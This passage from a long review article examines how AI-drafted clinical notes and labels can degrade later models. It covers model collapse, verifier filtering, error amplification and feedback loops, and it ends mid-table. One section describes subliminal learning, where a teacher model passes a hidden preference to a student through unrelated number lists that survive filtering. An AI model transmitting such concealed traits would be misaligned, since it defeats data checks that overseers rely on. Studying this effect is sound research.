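This result and the π²/6 limit are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add a fixed number of records per round and ask whether the error grows forever. Their synthetic labels contain only random error, and larger batches make the first model and the labels it generates more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the synthetic share constant, let the dataset grow, and assume that the gap between the real and synthetic labeling rules stays the same size. An AI scribe that regularly leaves out the same symptom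 fits the second set of assumptions better.

Developers could give synthetic records less weight, but Dohmatob and colleagues find that the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding them. They also tried mixing in real data over several rounds so that each model would write better synthetic data for the next. Performance again improved with scale, but the final model was still worse than one trained on the real portion alone. Both remedies require developers to know which records are real.

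### Letting a person or program choose

In the theories so far, nobody checks the synthetic data, but doctors are supposed to check every draft. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the effect of checking in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their setup, a model generates records, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the accepted records. The verifier, which may be a person or a stronger model, accepts a record if the answer is close enough to what it would expect.

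Rejecting records brings in outside information. Even if the verifier never supplies the right answer, the pattern of its choices pushes the model towards the verifier's beliefs. In the short run this can improve a model trained on few real records, because the filter removes random error, but if the verifier is biased, the filter adds that bias. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that, as long as the number of accepted records keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's beliefs and the influence of the original data fades. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence.

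The result depends on the size of the bias:

- With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth.
- With a slightly biased one, it improves at first, then levels off or becomes worse again.
- With a strongly biased one, it can end up worse than it started.

Yi and colleagues consider slight bias the most realistic case. If a hospital's reviewers believe that a certain operation requires five days in hospital when four is typical, they will reject too many short stays. Each successive model will move closer to five days, even if the first was right.

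They also tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real images. The verifier, a program trained on up to 60,000 real images, kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of image error, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality fell sharply without a verifier, and gains ended early or reversed when the verifier was weak.

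The researchers selected images separately for each digit because digits that are easy to draw would otherwise have crowded out the rest. Even then, the verifier rejected too many digits written in less common ways. A hospital program that keeps only the most typical-looking reports could likewise remove reports on unusual patients.

In a further test, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds. With filtering, its summaries improved at first and then levelled off, while the unfiltered model stayed near its starting score. The filter compared every summary with one written by a person, and a hospital can make this comparison only for cases that already have an independent human label.

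When a doctor reviews a draft, convergence to the doctor's beliefs is not a new danger, since models trained on ordinary human notes learn doctors' beliefs too. Doctors can also add a missing finding, which Yi and colleagues' verifier can't do. If the model never writes a pneumothorax report, rejecting its other reports won't produce one. But the theory assumes that the verifier's beliefs stay fixed. If the draft anchors the doctor, the doctor's signature adds much less outside information than the theory requires.

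*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model filter its own output by confidence, without an outside verifier. This may control random error, but it adds no new information about patients. In a study by He and colleagues, models became more confident in their own text as they became worse at predicting real clinical notes, so a confidence filter could favour the wrong reports.

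Another approach changes how a model learns. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that introduced a training method called truncated cross-entropy. Ordinary training adjusts a model a little for every word, including words it already predicts with near certainty. The new method ignores those words, on the theory that they are often typical machine output and teach the model little. Models trained this way could take in over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. The method is attractive for hospitals because they don't have to sort the notes by author first. But it only delays collapse, and it can't help with a symptom missing from the draft, because there is no word for the model to learn from.

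### Whether institutions really accumulate

Most hospitals keep their old notes and continue to add some human-written ones, a further safeguard that the π²/6 calculation does not assume. But a hospital can keep every record and still train its models almost as if new records had replaced the old ones.

Developers lose the older, human-written records when they train only on recent years. Suppose a hospital's doctors wrote every note from 2015 to 2024 and AI scribes drafted every note from 2025 to 2029. A dataset covering all 15 years would be two-thirds human-written, while one covering only the last five would contain no human-written notes. If scribes drafted only a fifth of the notes after 2024, the AI-drafted share would be about 7% of the full dataset and 20% of the recent one. The choice of years therefore matters most where nearly all doctors use AI scribes.

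*Collapse or Thrive*, a paper by Kazdan and colleagues, tested a compromise in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size subset. Performance declined gradually. This supports sampling from the whole archive when a hospital can't train on everything, but it gives little support for sampling only recent notes, which would leave out the oldest human records.

Some old records won't be available. Federal rules require American hospitals in Medicare to keep medical records for at least five years, and some states require longer. A hospital that deletes records after five years would have no notes from before AI scribes by five years after full adoption. When a hospital changes software vendors, it may move only medication lists, allergies and recent visits to the new system, and leave the rest in a read-only archive. Doctors can still look up an old note there, but a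 developer who queries the new database won't find it.

Codes change as well. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has several times as many diagnosis codes. Many of the new injury codes specify the left or right side of the body, which the old ones generally don't. A developer who wants a single set of labels has to discard that detail, reread the notes or guess. Police data changed in a similar way in 2021, when the FBI stopped collecting crime statistics under a system that generally counted only the most serious offence in an incident and moved fully to one that records several. A model trained on both kinds of data without adjustment would learn that incidents used to involve fewer offences.

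Even a preserved label can become outdated. The chest X-ray reports that He and colleagues used date from 2011 to 2016, so none of them describes a patient with COVID-19. A support desk's archive may be out of date within months if the company retires a product or reorganises its complaint categories.

The mathematics of Dohmatob and colleagues applies to old records too. They define synthetic data as any training data that differs in distribution from the test data, and an outdated human label can meet that definition as easily as a machine-written one. In the hospital where scribes draft a fifth of new notes, training on all 15 years of records reduces the AI-drafted share from 20% to 7%, but two-thirds of the records are then from before 2025. If the labels in those older records follow an outdated rule, then by the formula, including them helps only if their c² is less than about a twelfth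 of the AI drafts' c². This estimate is rough because it treats the two kinds of error as independent and doesn't account for a developer letting the model take the date into account.

Many labels barely go out of date, though. A broken rib looks the same on an X-ray from 2012 as on one from today, and old images of rare injuries are probably the most valuable part of the archive. But labels that depend on current treatments, definitions or billing rules need recent human judgement, which an archive can't provide.

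A hospital's own archive also does not protect it from what its scribe's vendor does. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from an unstable source. A model that learns only from stable sources does not collapse, even if all its data is synthetic. A scribe whose model never changes would be a stable source, so its successors would copy its mistakes, but the mistakes would not build up from round to round. A vendor that keeps retraining its scribe on notes the scribe drafted, without fresh human data, could create an unstable source.

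The number of vendors may matter too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model is more fragile when its synthetic data comes from a few sources instead of many. A few products account for most AI scribes in American hospitals that use Epic, so pooling notes from many of these hospitals would add patients but little variety in the software that drafted the notes.

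## The case that recorded errors are the larger danger

A program that assigns diagnosis codes or sorts support tickets writes no prose, so it can't lose vocabulary the way report-writing models do in model collapse. It can still get worse if developers retrain it on labels that include its own mistakes, a process called error amplification. The argument for worrying about this first is that a single retraining can start it and that wrong codes in the output look just like correct ones.

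### How a wrong prediction becomes a label

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, reduce the process to a short rule. Let y be the correct label for a patient, with 1 for someone who has a condition and 0 for someone who doesn't. The rule determines which label ends up in the record:

- If y is 1, the record shows 1.
- If y is 0 but the model predicts 1, the record shows 1 with probability p.
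- Otherwise, the record shows 0.

The next model trains on the recorded labels as if they were correct. The probability p depends on how often people follow a wrong prediction and how often that changes the record. To keep the analysis simple, the rule lets only false alarms enter the record. The results also apply if only missed cases can enter it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a coding program wrongly suggests the pneumonia code for 20% of the other 900. If staff accept every suggestion, 180 false codes join the 100 correct ones, and almost two-thirds of the patients with the code don't have the disease. A successor model trained on these codes learns to flag patients who resemble those 180, and its errors enter the next set of labels.

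In the main example that Adam and colleagues use, a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The death is recorded accurately, but the model's mistake caused it. This differs from a false pneumonia code, but the rule treats both the same way, so we can learn something about one from simulations of the other.

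### Two decades of simulated updates

The team had already tested the idea in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020). They used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 1996 and 2019, in which roughly 10% of patients died. They trained a model on the earliest years to predict death, then retrained it each year after relabeling as a death every survivor it had wrongly predicted would die.

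A model that was never updated did much worse than one retrained on correct labels, because patients and practices changed over the years. But it did better than one retrained on altered labels. A hospital that can't tell whether its labels are correct or altered therefore doesn't know whether retraining will help.

The clearest symptom was a rise in the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model flags as likely to die. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, this rate rose with each update, even though the researchers reset the model's alarm threshold every time to hold the rate at 20%. This failed because they had to set the threshold using the recorded labels, which no longer counted earlier false alarms as false.

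In a simplified example, a model flags 20% of survivors, and all of them enter the record as deaths. The developer then lowers the threshold until the model flags 20% of the remaining recorded survivors. The model now flags 36% of the true survivors, and after another round 49%. Each time, the developer's check against the record gives a rate of 20%. The true rate rose more slowly when the researchers kept the older, correct labels in the data.

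Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), can fail to show the problem at all. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In a test with a simple linear model, the order barely changed over 50 updates, so the AUC stayed level while false alarms multiplied. More flexible models also got the order wrong, so their AUC fell.

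The doctors' trust in the model had a large effect on the rate of false alarms, which grew more slowly if they followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. Their own error rate mattered much less than the model's. The researchers also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false alarms increased. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold rose so far that it produced few false alarms on the old data used to set the doctors' trust. Real doctors have a harder task because they usually can't check a model against correct labels.

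Hospitals that train only on recent records are especially exposed to recorded errors. Earlier research had recommended retraining on the past year alone, because a model trained that way adapted fastest when a hospital changed its record software in 2008. But when the model's errors fed back into its training data, this became one of the worst methods, and retraining on all the data was among the best. In the 2022 study by Adam and colleagues, frequent updates did no extra harm if developers kept the old data, but did clear harm if they trained on a moving window of recent cases.

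### Thresholds and flexible models

Before deployment, developers often set a model's alarm threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances how many cases the model finds against how many of its alarms are correct. In the 2022 study, this gave a false positive rate of 19% on the intensive-care data. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, performed slightly worse at first but better on average after 2002, because fewer errors entered the labels.

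Larger neural networks deteriorated faster when the initial false positive rate was 20%. With correct labels and enough data, a network with four hidden layers outperformed logistic regression, a much simpler method. With altered labels, logistic regression deteriorated far less, because the larger network could fit the individual mistakes. At an initial rate of 10%, network size made no clear difference. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its data, greatly reduced the damage.

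Adam and colleagues acknowledge that these are mostly worst-case results. Their main simulations set p to 1, so that every false alarm altered a label, and few hospitals follow a model that closely. Evidence from actual use is limited, but they cite one analysis of Zillow, an American property website, whose price estimates appear to have amplified errors in the housing market. When the site overestimated a home's value, the sale price tended to rise, and that price could then become training data for later estimates.

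### Why the wrong labels are hard to remove

Altered labels can be hard to find, which makes it hard to fix the data by dropping them. Adam and colleagues tried two methods that estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model. Both were better than chance at finding random mistakes in an income dataset. They were much worse at finding mistakes that came from the model, and on a credit-risk dataset they found these no better than chance.

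Random errors are easier to spot than systematic ones. A random error stands out because similar cases have a different label. But if a model mislabels a whole group of similar patients, their labels all agree, and a correct label may look out of place.

A cruder remedy worked better. Before retraining, the researchers deleted every new case that the model had predicted as positive. In the 2020 study, this worked almost as well as an ideal method that removed only the false labels. But it also deletes every positive case the model got right, so the positive cases that remain are mainly ones it missed. A hospital that did this for a rare disease could lose most of its new examples of the disease. Deleting these cases also improved the AUC even without any feedback, so part of the benefit may be specific to this dataset.

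In 2020, dropping only the cases the model was least confident about did worse than dropping positive cases at random. In 2022, the team also tested a correction that makes a model less likely to become very confident about positive labels. It needed few resources and was fairly effective on the intensive-care data, but less effective on the income data.

The most encouraging result is that simulated human correction slowed a model's deterioration more than a lower error rate did. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, and simulated reviewers corrected half of its errors. The other had a rate of 10% and no correction. About the same number of wrong labels entered the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated much less. A stricter threshold removes only the errors near the threshold, whereas the reviewers corrected errors of every kind at random. The next model therefore saw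 correct labels for patients similar to those who remained mislabelled.

Real reviewers don't choose at random, and they may catch the obvious errors but pass the plausible ones. A whole group of patients would then remain mislabelled, and the benefit would be smaller. Adam and colleagues warn that a prediction may already have biased the clinicians who have seen it, and suggest recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see the prediction for a random fraction of patients.

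### A support desk that misses urgent tickets

Missed cases can build up in the same way as false alarms. In an example with invented figures, a program sorts customer complaints into urgent and routine, and flags 80% of urgent complaints of the kind its training labels mark as urgent. Staff review the rest and correct the labels on a share c of the urgent complaints it missed. The next program trains only on the resulting labels.

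Let r be the share of truly urgent tickets that the record marks as urgent. The program finds 0.8r of them and misses 1 − 0.8r, of which staff restore a share c. The next value is therefore

r(next) = 0.8r + c(1 − 0.8r) = 0.8r(1 − c) + c

People labelled all the original tickets correctly, so r starts at 1. The table shows what happens next.

| Share of misses restored | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long-run level |
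|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 48% | 38% | 36% |
| 50% | 90% | 86% | 84% | 83% | 83% |

In the long run, r settles at c / (1 − 0.8(1 − c)). With 10% of misses restored, 36% of urgent tickets end up marked as urgent in the record, and the program finds only 29% of all urgent tickets. It still finds 80% of the tickets marked as urgent in its own labels, so a test against those labels gives the same score as on the first day.

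Keeping the old tickets slows the decline but doesn't change where it ends. If each program trains on equal batches from every round so far, and staff restore 10% of the misses, the tenth round of records marks 62% of urgent tickets instead of 38%. That share still falls toward 36%, because the original tickets make up less and less of the data.

The most important assumption is that staff restore a constant share, c, of the misses. If they start trusting the program and check less often, c falls and the record gets worse. If customers call again because their urgent complaints went unanswered, c rises. A support desk may well get such calls, but nobody is likely to report a missing diagnosis code.

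### When the damage stays within bounds

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove that such a process can remain stable for any number of rounds. In each round, a dataset gains m examples that people labelled and k examples that the latest model labelled. The researchers follow one measure of bias, such as the share of nurses among the people in a set of pictures. A training method is consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the bias of their training data to within a small error δ. The total increase in bias then never exceeds

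δ × (m + k) / m

For example, suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of pictures are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse, since it is then right two-thirds of the time. If those labels are used to train the next model, its training data will overstate the share of nurses. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds as nurses is less accurate, but it preserves the proportions in the data.

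The bound also applies to the ticket example, whose equation is the same if people independently label a random share c of all tickets. The program flags 80% of the tickets its labels mark as urgent, so δ is at most 20 percentage points. If people label half the tickets, the bound is 40 points, so the program always finds at least 60% of the urgent ones. It settles at 67% according to the equation. If people label a tenth, the bound is 200 points, which guarantees nothing.

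If scribes draft 20% of a hospital's notes and doctors write the rest unaided, the factor is only 1.25. It rises to 5 if scribes draft 80%, and it has no upper limit if they draft every note and doctors add no independent judgement.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset had grown. In another experiment, a model identified the sex of people in pictures of activities such as cooking. Among activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when it labelled half. Most of the distortion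 was present before any feedback, which suggests that a developer can learn a good deal by checking the first model.

They also tested GPT-2 on completing sentences, counting quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With beam search, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds and exceeded the predicted limit. With a method closer to random sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

Calibration is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. A coding program could assign pneumonia to the right number of patients but the wrong individuals, and every hospital total would look correct. A doctor wants the most likely diagnosis for a patient, not a random one chosen to keep the hospital's statistics in proportion. The theory also assumes that the mix of incoming cases stays the same, but in hospitals it often changes.

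### When a good prediction changes the outcome

A model's correct predictions can also damage its future training data, as when doctors act on a sepsis warning and prevent the sepsis. Adam and colleagues do not count this as error amplification because no one has made a mistake.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data from 130,000 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess. They criticised earlier work on feedback loops for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. The key quantity in their simulation is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome.

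Even at a rate of 5%, one retraining cut the AUC of a model predicting death in intensive care from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold set to find 90% of deaths, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly rated low-risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected after a reassuring score, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The published version (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023) reports a loss of specificity of 9% to 39% after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

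One model can also affect another by changing the records it trains on. Vaid and colleagues simulated a program that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, so some patients who would have died from the consequences of that injury survived. When a model for predicting death was later trained on those records, its specificity fell from 63% to 58% at an effective intervention rate of 5%. The death model's developers might not know that the kidney program existed.

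The researchers tried to repair the data by removing patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or by marking those patients in the new model's input. Neither remedy fully restored performance. Both require hospitals to record who acted on which prediction, and many don't.

In a hospital's checks, a model looks better than it is when its mistakes become labels, and worse than it is when doctors prevent the outcomes it predicts, because its correct warnings then look like false alarms. In simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), a model's apparent sensitivity (the share of cases it finds) was off by about 40% when the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A hospital might therefore retrain or abandon a good model. Ansari and colleagues estimate what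 would have happened without the model, and their corrected figures closely match the true ones. The method depends on knowing how well the treatment works, and on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced who received it.

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, provides some evidence from real use. Since October 2020, it has predicted every hour which patients on the medical wards will deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, it sends high-risk alerts to the phones of doctors and the charge nurse. For a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

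The team used these observations to simulate retraining at several effective intervention rates, and judged 10% closest to what they had seen. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. If each one lowered the AUC by the full 2%, it would take about five to match the loss that Vaid and colleagues found after one. This suggests that the earlier simulation's figures may be too pessimistic for some hospitals, though it doesn't refute that simulation, because the models and patients differ. Removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate appeared to help.

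The results on prevented outcomes apply only partly to AI-drafted records. As Vaid and colleagues point out, treatment can't change a diagnosis a patient already has. A program that suggests a pneumonia code doesn't prevent the pneumonia, so the main risk is that the code is wrong.

Police records have a further problem because patrols affect which crimes officers discover. Adam and colleagues describe a 2018 proof by Ensign and colleagues about a model that sends officers wherever they have found the most crime. If the model learns only from crimes officers discover, it eventually sends all of them to the area whose crime rate was slightly higher at the start, even if every report in its data is accurate.

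### Traits that pass through unrelated text

So far, the harm has come from wrong labels or from outcomes that a model changed. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

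Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a preference for cats through the numbers it generates when the student starts from the same base model. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training a student with the same internal structure to imitate those numbers can change it in a similar way, so it picks up the preference too.

If AI-drafted notes had this effect, removing suspicious sentences would not be enough. Suppose an AI scribe tends to reassure patients too readily, and a hospital deletes every reassuring passage before training a successor. The remaining text might still pass on the tendency. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) cites recent work in which a bias passed to a student model after researchers had removed every explicit reference to it, and no data-cleaning method they tested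 reliably stopped this.

Some trace of the bias may remain, though. Jürß and Liò compared the general meaning of the suspect text with that of clean text, and used the difference to guess the topic of the bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their guesses scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they didn't. A hospital that knows which scribe it used would therefore have an advantage in identifying the bias.

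The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to it and leaving the original unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each question. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% for the original model.

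No one has shown that subliminal learning occurs with medical notes, which contain facts about real patients and often a doctor's corrections. It is most plausible where a vendor fine-tunes a model on notes drafted by another copy of the same model. A small classifier trained from scratch on diagnosis codes shares no base model with the scribe, so subliminal learning can't affect it. Filtering by content still fails there because a wrong label can look just like a correct one, as when the support desk's program labels an urgent ticket "routine".

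## The case that signed AI drafts are good enough

Doctors made mistakes in their notes long before AI scribes existed, so an AI-drafted record only has to be as good as the note it replaces. A doctor also reads each draft before signing it, which should remove many of the scribe's mistakes. Anyone who accepts both points has little reason to change how developers extract labels. There is good evidence that human-written records contain many errors, but much less evidence that doctors correct the AI drafts they review.

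### Mistakes in human records

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated other notes. If a doctor records a wrong diagnosis once and colleagues copy it into later notes for a year, a developer may find it in a dozen notes and mistake each copy for a new judgement.

People also make mistakes when they collect data from records or summarize them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a test in which a model and human reviewers agreed 90% of the time when extracting information for quality reports. Human error explained four of the ten disagreements. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians.

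Labels outside medicine have similar problems. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four datasets in which each example pairs a source text with a second text, such as a summary, and the label records whether the two are consistent. They had four language models relabel 160 examples from each dataset and combined the models' answers. When the combined answer differed from the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either one.

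| Type of text | Models disagreed with original label | Original label was wrong | Models were right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models were good at finding suspicious labels, especially when they were confident. When they disagreed with a human label at above 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Removing or reversing suspicious labels improved models trained on the data by up to 4%. But in three of the four datasets, the original label was right in most disagreements, so always replacing it with the models' answer would have added more mistakes than it removed.

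The experts checked only the disagreements, so a mistake that the models shared with the original annotators counted as a correct label. Shared mistakes are probably more common in AI-drafted records, because a similar model may have suggested the original label.

### AI drafts against doctors' notes

The two randomised trials of AI scribes that Wolfe and Welsh (2026) review in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* provide little evidence about accuracy. In the first, 238 physicians were assigned to use one of two scribes or neither. One product cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other made no clear difference. According to Fox and colleagues, the researchers asked doctors about errors but did not audit the notes. The second trial, with 66 clinicians, found less exhaustion and better compliance with billing-code rules. Better compliance may mean that the codes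 are more complete, but it doesn't show that patients have the diseases those codes name.

Direct comparisons of the quality of AI and human notes have produced conflicting results. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher for all five visits. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap was especially large for a patient with back pain, for whom the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

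In a much smaller outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 across 18 pairs. Raters found the AI notes more thorough but slightly less accurate. The two studies may conflict partly because the outpatient clinicians wrote their notes during ordinary work, while the veterans' study took place outside a real clinic. Notes from ordinary work are a better guide to the records that AI is replacing.

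*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a vendor's study of 97 visits, found that AI notes were more thorough and better organised than physicians' notes, but raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes, compared with 20% of the physicians' notes. Because the test found invented content in a fifth of doctors' own notes, Fox and colleagues suspect that the results reflect how the test works as much as how well the AI scribe performs.

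All three comparisons used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a rating scale whose scores can depend heavily on the rater. In an older study of 220 emergency department notes, two raters' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A difference of two or three points across 18 pairs of notes is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Error rates vary even more. Kuhn cites one test in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or misrecorded 26.3% of the key clinical details. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors checked 356 drafts from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. If that last rate held for all 7,545 drafts in the pilot,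 about 400 contained such an error.

Fox and colleagues show how far these figures depend on the definition of an error. They gave 142 consultations, most of them simulated, to three commercial scribes and had AI models check the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts. The models were told to reject any supposed error they could reasonably defend, and they still found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. In blind checks of small samples, one clinician upheld 20 of 21 errors and another upheld all 12. The researchers then rechecked 115 of the notes with an instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of those notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

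An error rate for AI drafts can show whether they are worse than doctors' notes only if the same raters judge both by the same standard. The studies that do this suggest unedited drafts are usually more thorough than notes from a busy clinic, but probably somewhat less accurate.

### Patients whose words are harder to capture

Average quality can also hide differences between patients. Wolfe and Welsh describe a 2020 test of five commercial speech recognition systems in which more than 20% of recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% for White speakers. Current systems may do better. In the veterans' study, the gap between AI and human notes was wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

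*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 55% of the errors into the note and the other 60%. When the interpreter misreported the patient's words, the rates were 80% and 100%. When the interpreter misreported the clinician's words, they were 30% and 20%, presumably because the scribe could use the clinician's original statement. These results are a weak argument against scribes in particular, since a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would also write down the interpreter's version.

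AI-written notes can also omit unspoken observations in other professions. A social worker on a home visit may notice an empty fridge, or a child who goes quiet when a parent enters the room. An AI note-taker that only hears the conversation will leave these out unless the social worker describes them aloud or adds them later. If a developer then extracts signs of neglect from the notes, families whose problems were visible but never mentioned will look safe.

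AI scribes may look better than they are because doctors choose when to use them. Wolfe and Welsh find that doctors in emergency departments have mostly used them for less urgent patients who don't need an interpreter. So the AI-drafted notes come mainly from easier visits, and their average quality could fall if hospitals begin using scribes for all patients.

### What doctors change before signing

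Doctors edit AI drafts, but some edit far more than others. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the median note had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no changes. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that differences between individual clinicians explained more of the variation in editing than specialty did, and that a small group of clinicians barely edited. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their AI-drafted notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer.

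A doctor who signs an AI draft without editing it may have read it carefully and found nothing to fix. In Taylor and colleagues' study, doctors found no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed. But the signature doesn't show which drafts the doctor checked.

Doctors' edits often concern facts that matter for labels. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits from 200 visits. Tests and procedures were involved in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One doctor changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a more specific diagnosis for seizures that resist medication. Changes to tone or expressed certainty were much less common. The sample included only notes that doctors had edited, so it doesn't show how often doctors edit AI drafts.

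Doctors may also correct a bias in the drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, which suggests that drafts tend to sound too certain. Changing "due to pneumonia" to "likely due to pneumonia" can determine whether an extraction program counts the diagnosis as confirmed. The size of the effect varied between vendors, so labels from two hospitals could differ because they use AI scribes from different vendors.

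All these studies count what doctors changed, so they don't measure what doctors missed. Taylor Anderson, who led one of the simulated tests of scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that enters the patient's chart. This is a serious gap because the optimistic case is about signed notes, while most of the evidence is about drafts. The closest figure is in the review *For the record*, which reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the review warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

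### How many mistakes review catches

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting errors in drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

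These doctors were answering messages from fictitious patients. A doctor who reviews a visit note has just spoken to the patient and may notice more. Doctors can also be selective in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them.

Anchoring can be much stronger when the person has to interpret an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly.

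| Reader's experience | Without a wrong suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
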